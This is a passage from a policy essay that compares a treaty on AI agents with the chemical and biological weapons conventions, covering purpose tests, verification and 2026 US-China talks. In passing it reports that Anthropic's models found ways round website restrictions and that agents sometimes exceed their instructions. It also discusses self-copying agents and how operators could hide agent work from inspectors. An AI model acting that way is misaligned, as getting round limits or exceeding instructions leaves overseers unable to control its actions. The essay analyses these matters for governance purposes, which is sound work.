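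| Penetration-testing agent | Find security holes for a hospital that has requested the test | Try to break into 400 listed hospital machines | 12 | 60 hours, over a weekend |
| General assistant | Help with whatever the customer asks | The customer's e-mail, calendar, files, bank and shopping accounts | 5 million, one per customer | Continuous |
| Self-copying network agent | Repair a security flaw wherever it exists | Log in to any machine it can reach; install the repair and a copy of itself | 1 at first, with no limit | Until it finds no unrepaired machine |

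The invoice agent passes the draft article's test, because an auditor who knows how many bills the firm receives can see that one copy and two hours a night are reasonable. Suppose instead that the bookkeeper had clicked "allow all" during setup, so that the agent could pay any sum to any account. She meant no harm, but the agent would fail because the firm could not justify the extra power. That result is useful, since anyone who sent the firm a forged bill would profit from that power. But the draft article doesn't help if the agent pays a genuine supplier twice, because it does so within permissions that the firm can justify.

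The penetration-testing agent does the same things as an intruder's agent and may run on identical software. The hospital's written request and the list of 400 machines make it lawful. An inspector can also check the agent against them, since a copy that attacked an unlisted machine or was still working on Monday afternoon would be outside its purpose.

The number of copies is less informative here. Twelve copies working for 60 hours do 720 hours of work, which 720 copies could do in one hour, and a hospital that wanted the test finished that quickly could justify using all 720. The security firm also keeps the agent between contracts, when there is no request and no list, and a new list takes seconds to load. An inspector could therefore judge each test the firm carries out, but would learn very little from examining the agent in storage.

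The draft article does not work for a general assistant, because the assistant's stated purpose is broad enough to justify any permission, running all day, and a copy for every customer. If a customer then asks it to find out where his ex-wife has moved, that request changes the purpose but not the permissions, the number of copies or the running time. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has the same difficulty in principle, because a cylinder of chlorine can become a weapon when its owner changes his mind. But the owner then has to move the cylinder, load it and release the gas, and somebody may notice.

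One remedy would be to end the assistant's access after each job. It would get access to the bank account when the customer asked it to pay a bill, and lose that access after paying. An inspector could then compare each job with the powers the assistant used for it. Customers would probably resent this, since they buy such assistants to be asked less, and people who see forty permission requests a day stop reading them.

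The European rule on contained microbes would lead to a different result, because it applies the stricter class when the right one is in doubt. It would put assistants, the most popular kind of agent, under heavy restrictions until their makers produced evidence that lighter ones were enough. That is a serious drawback, but the burden of proof would at least fall on the companies that hold the evidence.

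The self-copying network agent fails the test most clearly, although its purpose is kind. The Welchia worm, released in August 2003, was a similar attempt without AI. It spread through the same Windows flaw as a malicious worm, Blaster. It deleted Blaster from the machines it reached, downloaded Microsoft's patch and was programmed to delete itself in 2004. Its traffic still clogged networks, including one that served the US Navy and Marine Corps. Its author might have pleaded good intentions, which might have been a defence under a test of intention.

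Unlimited copying onto strangers' computers to distribute a repair would fail a test of justification, because the owners can install the repair themselves. A researcher could justify a self-copying agent on ten machines with no outside connection, a cap on copies and a date for deleting them all. For this kind of agent, the purpose test would impose the same requirements as a biosafety officer would.

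### Substitutes for quantity

Quantity is poor evidence for software because agents can copy themselves. If every copy of an agent starts another copy every ten minutes, one agent becomes 64 in an hour, 4,096 in two hours and 262,144 in three. An inspector's count at noon would be useless by one o'clock.

Biology has a milder form of this problem. Bacteria multiply too, and less than a gram of anthrax killed 66 people at Sverdlovsk. This is one reason to inspect a laboratory's fermenters, the tanks in which it grows microbes, as well as its freezers. But growing anthrax in bulk takes equipment, skilled staff and days of work. An AI agent's closest equivalent to a fermenter is the computer it runs on, so computing power is an obvious substitute for quantity.

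Large data centres are hard to hide, which is an advantage of using computing power as a measure. Its main weakness is that it measures capacity, not use. The same building could serve five million assistants or run thousands of intruders, and it would look the same from outside. Computing power is also a poor guide to ability. In an example in Anthropic's 2026 policy, a developer uses three times as much computation three times as efficiently, which amounts to a ninefold increase. An inspector who counted chips would see only the threefold part. Small models escape the measure altogether. Vaid ran one on a single graphics card.

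Anthropic has given computation a more modest role. From October 2024 its policy required a full assessment of a model after a fourfold rise in effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for efficiency, or after six months of accumulated improvements. A rise was a reason for review, not evidence of wrongdoing. The CWC's production thresholds work similarly.

An agent's permissions are much more closely related to the harm it can do. One threshold in the 2026 policy is based on permissions and covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, whether someone directs them to do so deliberately or inadvertently. The policy doesn't quantify "extensive", and it is hard to see what unit it could use.

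A list of permissions can also understate what an agent is able to do. NotPetya collected passwords as it spread, and Anthropic's models found ways round restrictions on websites. An agent that can only send e-mail may persuade a person to do something the agent has no permission to do. Also, each business that uses an agent holds its own list, and no government has a register of them.

The number of running copies is the easiest of these to count, at least for the company whose servers they run on. Nobody can count copies on private machines without searching the machines. But a copy that works ten times as fast does the work of ten, so an operator could get around a limit of 100 copies by buying faster ones. It is also unclear what counts as a copy. A program that deals with a thousand customers in turn could count as one agent or as a thousand, and the operator would choose whichever number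 kept it within the limit.

A better measure might compare the work an agent does with the work its job needs. The penetration test took 720 agent-hours for 400 machines, or 1.8 hours each, and a regulator with records of similar tests could say whether that was normal. The regulator would have to update its idea of normal often, because each faster model would lower the hours a firm could justify.

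The deployer also writes the statement of purpose, so it can ask for more power by stating a broader purpose. A vaccine maker can do this less easily, because the number of people or cattle to vaccinate limits how much material it can plausibly need. Deployers whose agents handle bills or hospital machines are limited in the same way, so for such agents the draft article could work about as well as the BWC's wording does for vaccines. A general assistant has no such limit, and unless its access lapses between jobs, an inspector has nothing to measure the assistant's powers against.

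## Why states gave up chemical and biological weapons, and whether they would limit agents the same way

A purpose test binds only the states that accept it. States accepted one for biological weapons in 1972 and another for chemical weapons in 1993. People who want a similar treaty on AI agents often suggest that states did so because nobody could control the weapons, which would make uncontrollable AI agents natural candidates for the next ban. History partly supports this explanation, but armies have also kept weapons they could not fully control.

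### Gas that blew back

The British army first used poison gas at Loos, in northern France, on 25 September 1915. Its engineers opened thousands of chlorine cylinders. On part of the front the wind was too weak or blew the wrong way. A gas officer there warned his commanders, who ordered him to go ahead, and the chlorine drifted into the British trenches. British gas injured more than 2,000 British soldiers in the battle but killed very few of them. Where the wind was better, the cloud helped Scottish troops capture the village of Loos.

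Generals on both sides concluded they needed a better way to deliver gas. From 1916 they relied more and more on shells, which could put it behind the enemy's front line in most winds. By the end of the war gas had injured about a million soldiers and killed perhaps 90,000. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use, but Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would no longer be bound if another country broke the ban, and the great powers went on making gas. A treaty banning possession was not signed until 1993, by which time armies could control gas far better than the British had at Loos in 1915.

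### Nixon's decision in 1969

The difficulty of controlling the weapons' effects had more influence on the ban on biological weapons. In a July 1969 report to the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, a group of experts described some chemical and biological weapons as "potentially unconfined in their effects". They estimated that one bomber carrying biological agents could affect up to 100,000 square kilometres, compared with about 60 for one carrying nerve gas.

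In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and end its offensive programme. He called the weapons' consequences "unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable" and said the weapons might cause global epidemics. He also supported the aims of a British draft treaty, which led to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

Nixon's other decisions fit this explanation less well. He kept the American chemical arsenal and renounced only the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals. But in February 1970 he gave up toxins, which do not multiply or spread from person to person and so are no harder to contain than nerve gas.

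In private, Nixon gave a different reason. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later led the investigation at Sverdlovsk, had argued to the administration that germ weapons were cheap, so the United States had an interest in not showing poorer countries how to make one that could threaten American cities. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread infectious agents over very large areas. Nixon therefore gave up a weapon that might well have worked, but that a nuclear power did not need and that would have helped weaker states more.

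### Weapons that armies could do without

Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), argue that few states have adopted biological weapons mainly because the weapons have low military value. By their count, only about two dozen countries have run organised programmes since 1900. Most of these programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. The only large-scale use was Japan's, against China in the Second World War. France, Britain and the United States dropped their programmes and relied on nuclear weapons. According to Cross and Carus, states willingly agree to give up weapons that seem useless, especially if they gain diplomatic credit for doing so.

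Their figures also suggest that the treaty had little immediate effect. The number of active offensive programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, just after the BWC came into force. All the Western programmes had ended by the end of the 1960s, before the treaty existed.

James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank on European policy, also thinks that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, partly because they are as likely to infect the attacker as the target. Cross and Carus add that the uncontrolled spread of COVID-19 probably made states even less interested in releasing a contagious germ. On this view, a weapon is less useful when its user can't control it. A general can't plan an offensive around a disease that takes days to work and may then spread through his own troops.

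Lack of control was probably not enough by itself to make states give up chemical and biological weapons. Nuclear fallout also drifts with the wind, but the states that have nuclear weapons have kept them because they value them so highly.

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that gas was useful in the First World War and not obviously crueller than high explosive, so its military usefulness does not explain the ban. He attributes its special status partly to historical accident, including an old revulsion at poison, an 1899 declaration against gas projectiles that no one yet had, and fear between the wars of gas attacks on cities. Once governments had set gas apart, each later use caused a scandal, which reinforced the taboo.

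Price's account explains why gas carries a stigma that shrapnel does not, but it is less good at explaining when states gave gas up. The United States and the Soviet Union made tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons during the Cold War, despite the taboo. In the final years of the negotiations, the United States still wanted to keep 2% of its stock until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty. President George H. W. Bush dropped that demand in May 1991, after the Cold War had ended and the American-led coalition had defeated Iraq without using gas. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s had also made other governments more eager to keep chemical weapons from states like Iraq.

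Cross and Carus credit the taboo on biological weapons with making states hide their programmes, but not with preventing them. That seems right. A taboo makes being caught worse for the offender, so it has more effect when offenders are likely to be caught. No such taboo exists for software, and people are unlikely to react to an agent that deletes a database the way they react to poison.

### The conditions for successful arms control

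Lamberth and Scharre's account of why arms control succeeds or fails includes lack of control, usefulness and taboo. They say that whether states want arms control depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its "perceived horribleness". A weapon may seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, is indiscriminate or threatens political stability. Whether control is feasible depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can comply with it and verify that others do, and how many states have to take part.

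The ratings in the table apply these conditions to the three cases. They are not Lamberth and Scharre's own, and some are debatable.

| Condition | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Good: slow and unpredictable, and nuclear powers had a substitute | Fairly good by 1993: protective suits reduce the effect | Poor: useful in intelligence, planning, logistics and hacking |
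| Perceived horribleness | High | High | Low for most agents, higher for those that kill or spread |
| Clear rule | Fairly good, except for defensive research | Good, except for law enforcement | Poor: people disagree about what counts as an agent |
| Ability to comply | Good: states seldom make germ weapons by accident | Good | Doubtful: agents sometimes exceed their instructions |
| Verification | Poor | Fairly good for stockpiles and large plants | Poor for software, better for large data centres |
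| Few states needed | Fairly good: few have had programmes | Fairly good: eight states declared stockpiles | Good for the most capable models, poor for published ones |

Biological weapons do well on desirability and badly on verification, and states banned them anyway. AI agents do badly on both.

The rating for ability to comply may be the most worrying for an agent treaty. Lamberth and Scharre describe how Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. An agent that entered another country's power grid by mistake could have a similar effect, even under a treaty, if the other government took it for an attack.

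Restraint also depends on the fear of retaliation in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that unilateral restraint was rare. Germany had nerve agents in the Second World War, but CNAS notes that it never used gas against a power that could respond with gas. The threat weakens when the victim cannot tell who attacked. Cross and Carus think biological weapons remain useful mostly because an attacker can deny using them. Hacking agents have the same advantage.

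### What states would be giving up

The largest difference between agents and the banned weapons is that agents are more useful. Chemical companies made their money from plastics, fertilisers and medicines, and hardly any from nerve gas. The main American chemical industry association supported the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Companies that sell agents to banks and hospitals can sell nearly the same product to an army, and a hospital's penetration tester needs an agent with many of the same skills that an intruder would want.

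Governments are also reluctant to give up an economic lead. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, Mahmood (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone might be safer if all slowed down, but nobody wants to slow down alone. No government ever considered leadership in anthrax existential, but Mahmood writes that both the United States and China see leadership in AI that way.

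The general purpose criterion partly answers this, because it would let states keep all their useful agents and give up only the hostile ones, just as they kept their chlorine. But the hostile ones are valuable too. Armed forces already use hacking to spy on and disrupt their enemies, and agents let them do more of it with fewer people. A rule against agents "for hostile purposes" would require them to give up something they are using, while the Western powers that gave up germ weapons had never relied on those weapons.

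A narrower rule, covering only self-spreading agents that nobody can recall, would have better prospects. Such an agent is much less attractive to an army than one its operators can steer, because it may spread to the army's own country. The NotPetya malware, which Western governments blamed on the Russian military, also infected Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. Lack of control reduces the military value of these agents, as it did for germs, so a government might give them up without losing much. Their effects are also more indiscriminate than those of other agents, so the argument that they are too horrible to use would be stronger.

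The ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent for such a narrow rule. In 1995 states prohibited laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The protocol does not limit a laser's power or any other technical property. Lamberth and Scharre point out that states therefore did not have to predict how the technology would develop, and that the ban has held. CNAS concludes that early rules on new weapons are more likely to last if they concern the intent behind a weapon rather than its technical details. The ban is good evidence that a purpose test can work outside chemistry and biology. But armies could still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily, so this ban, too, required states to give up little.

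Lamberth and Scharre think states may find it easier to ban a weapon before their armed forces depend on it. But they note that states unsure of a new weapon's value tend to keep the option open. Militaries regard AI as "game-changing", and even if that is exaggerated, the belief makes them less willing to limit it.

Lewis is more sceptical. He says that AI "is not a weapon", that calls for international agreements on it are premature, and that governments should amend existing treaties where AI makes a weapon more dangerous. He thinks nobody understands AI well enough to set lasting performance thresholds, like the limits on range and payload that states use for missile exports. He also suspects that people like blanket bans because these spare them the work of identifying specific risks. Lamberth and Scharre's cases suggest that he is too dismissive of bans, because states have complied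 with complete bans on landmines, gas and germs better than with rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. Still, they concede that a ban on AI could never be as clear as a ban on gas.

### What kept the chemical ban

States can promise to give up a weapon more easily than they can convince rivals that they have done so. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major non-nuclear agreements since the Second World War that required verification: a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which states have since abandoned, and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

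The CWC's system has four main parts, and the first two are declaration and destruction. A state declares any chemical weapons it has, the factories that made them, and any civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts. It then destroys the weapons while OPCW inspectors watch. Eight states declared stockpiles, totalling about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The United States destroyed the last of this declared stock in Kentucky in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline.

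Third, inspectors make routine visits to industrial plants, about 240 a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. They compare a plant's records and equipment with its declaration, and they may take samples. Sampling helps because reactors and pipes can hold traces of chemicals long after operators have cleaned them.

The fourth part is the challenge inspection. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a comparison of five security agreements, explain that any member can demand one at short notice and that the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. To protect itself, the accused state may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the site, and it may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers before they enter.

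In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no state asked for a challenge inspection. Governments may have feared a challenge in return, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The threat of inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

In Syria, inspectors supervised the removal and destruction of the chemical weapons that the government declared, and those weapons never reached a battlefield. But the Assad government left a lot out of its declaration. It listed 27 sites linked to chemical weapons, and after it fell, the OPCW suspected that there were more than 100. Investigators had also identified the culprit in several attacks. Wasil and colleagues describe how the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021, but Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, which had the power to punish it and could not agree to do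 so.

### A biological ban without inspectors

The BWC has none of this. Wasil and colleagues count three full-time staff in its support unit, against about 500 people at the OPCW. BWC parties rely instead on yearly declarations, which cover biodefence work and unusual disease outbreaks.

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that look after the BWC's founding documents, committed the worst breach of the treaty. It signed in 1972 and the following year set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian laboratories and factories that made biological weapons. According to Wasil and colleagues, Biopreparat eventually employed more than 50,000 people, produced enormous quantities of anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some biological agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. American agencies had suspected a breach at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but the outside world learned the programme's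 scale only from defectors, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

The parties then tried to add verification. Experts began studying possible methods in 1992, and the parties set up a negotiating group in 1994. By 2001 the group had produced a draft protocol of about 200 pages, which would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits to some of them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Ambassador Donald Mahley said that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The United States also feared that visitors would learn the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

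Mahley's technical objection was sound, although critics accused the United States of ruining the treaty's best chance of success. A state could have grown germs in a brewery or a vaccine plant outside the declaration rules, and inspectors visiting its declared sites would have found nothing. But his two complaints conflict, because inspections strict enough to find a hidden programme would also have exposed more commercial secrets.

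Wasil and colleagues conclude from these cases that verification is "essential" to international agreements, including any on AI. The contrast between the two treaties is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The BWC has never had inspectors, yet Cross and Carus report that the number of states pursuing biological weapons is at or near its historical low, probably because few states wanted them. Verification matters most when states are strongly tempted to cheat. That temptation would be stronger with AI agents than it was with biological weapons, so verification is more important for agents.

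Wasil and colleagues draw two other lessons that seem sounder. The first is that states join partly for the benefits, so the OPCW helps its members with peaceful chemistry, and an AI body could share safe applications in the same way. The CWC also penalizes states that stay out, since its members may not trade the more dangerous industrial chemicals with them. The second lesson is that inspectors depend on others for enforcement. A treaty on agents that sent its worst cases to the Security Council would face the vetoes of the United States, China and Russia, which would probably have the most capable military agents.

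### What an inspector of agents could see

Large data centres would be easiest for an inspector of AI agents to observe, because they use so much electricity and give off so much heat that satellites can find most of them.

But the buildings show how much computing is available, not how it is used, and even a large training run may not stand out. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A run of 10^25 operations then needs about 290,000 chip-days, which 3,200 chips could complete in three months. They would draw roughly five megawatts, which is ordinary for a commercial data centre. The largest runs need far more power and are much easier to spot. Lewis recalls that restrictions on breweries were even considered in early efforts to control biological weapons, because breweries use similar equipment. AI regulators would have the same difficulty with ordinary cloud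 computing.

An inspector could learn more with the owner's cooperation. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips automatically store occasional fingerprints of the model they are training. The developer would later hand over a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to check that the results matched the fingerprints. This could show how much computation the run used and what data went into it, without inspectors taking a copy of the model, but it would reveal little about how people later used the model.

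To learn that, inspectors would need deployment logs, the records a company keeps of each step its agents take. They could draw a random sample of jobs and compare each agent's permissions and running time with its stated purpose, much as OPCW inspectors compare a plant's output with its declaration. The logs would contain medical notes, trade secrets and private letters, so companies would have to redact much of them before inspection. Mahley's objection would also apply, because a dishonest operator could keep perfect logs for its declared servers and do its hostile work on others.

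Several things would stay hidden even from a well-equipped inspectorate:

- copies of published or stolen models on private machines;
- small changes to a model that remove its safeguards, which need far less computation than training it did;
- instructions that turn an ordinary agent into a hostile one, unless the inspectors happen to sample that job;
- agents inside military networks, which no government would willingly open to a rival.

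Lamberth and Scharre also warn that a state could update its software after the inspectors left, which is far easier than rebuilding a missile. They suggest using devices that monitor software continuously, or building the permitted functions into the chips themselves. But with continuous monitoring, they warn, a routine update just before a war could set off an alarm and convince the other side that its rival was cheating. The 108 hours that the CWC allows a challenged state would also be far more time than anyone needs to delete an agent.

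Lamberth and Scharre also suggest regulating what outsiders can see. States worried about swarms of small AI-guided drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. That could work for physical weapons, but a hacking agent has no physical form to observe, and other states can observe its behaviour only when it reaches their own systems.

Cross and Carus use Tristan Volpe's term "dead zone" for technologies that are deeply embedded in civilian industry and whose military uses outsiders cannot distinguish from peaceful ones. Verification for these technologies has to be very intrusive and may still miss violations. They put biotechnology in this category, and most AI agents belong in it too. Training the very largest models is probably the main exception, since it still needs a site that satellites can find.

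### Washington and Beijing in the autumn of 2026

One advantage of inspecting the most capable agents rather than germs is that the system would need few members at first. Lewis thinks that more participants make a meaningful agreement less likely and that one without China would have limited value, so he would not start at the UN. The United States and China have begun talks, but on measures much less ambitious than inspections.

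The United States and China took the first step during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The fact sheet did not define an incident. According to the fact sheet, both leaders agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called the talks an "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

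The incident channel is meant to keep a mistake from leading to retaliation, as one did in August 1940. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company by mistake, a quick and credible message might prevent retaliation. The channel would work better if the two governments agreed beforehand on which incidents they had to report. One company's agent hacking another company may not count as a reportable incident. Washington might also learn of an incident too late to warn anyone, as Anthropic took seven months to discover one of its own.

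The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that by 11 November the planned dialogue had grown to include sharing methods for testing models, and that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the two countries to reduce risks together while still competing.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both presidents agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This went further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

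But Bessent described the commitment in two ways. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that "major military actions" should not start without a human being. Under the second version, a general could order an offensive and leave drones or hacking agents to choose every target. Involvement is also a weaker word than control, since an officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds is involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. No inspector could check it, since a human's part in a decision leaves little evidence outside the command post.

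Both governments kept competing. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the two presidents were far apart on international rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already written in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which seems to exclude anything like the OPCW.

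Mahmood sees a deeper obstacle in the gap between the United States and China. He says past bilateral treaties on strategic arms were between equals, or came after the weaker side had decided it could not win the race. China produces only about 4% as much AI computing power as the United States, and its laboratories are by some estimates six to twelve months behind. Some American policymakers want to extend that lead to two years before they negotiate. China has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind, and Lewis suspects it might negotiate mainly to slow the Americans down.

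The rule about equals applies better to missiles than to biological weapons. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, which it could do because it didn't think it was losing much. More than 180 states of every size have since joined the BWC. The United States does value the most capable agents, so Mahmood's argument is probably right about them in the near term. The argument is less convincing for self-spreading agents, because a two-year lead doesn't protect a country from one that escapes.

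### Repairing the biological treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no means of verifying compliance, more than fifty years after states signed it. Verification has become more pressing because the US government said in April 2025 that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes. Russia denies having one.

In December 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it, with compliance and verification on the agenda. These were their first formal talks on verification since the 2001 protocol collapsed. In December 2024 the group came close to agreeing on two new bodies, one to review advances in science and the other to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology, but it could not reach consensus. Neither body would have carried out inspections, and verification was even harder to agree on.

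Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. AI might help search trade records, scientific papers and disease reports for signs of a hidden programme, but it would not remove Mahley's objection, because the system would find little if a programme kept its work out of those records.

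The parties told the working group to finish before their next review conference, which is due by the end of 2027. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block the result.
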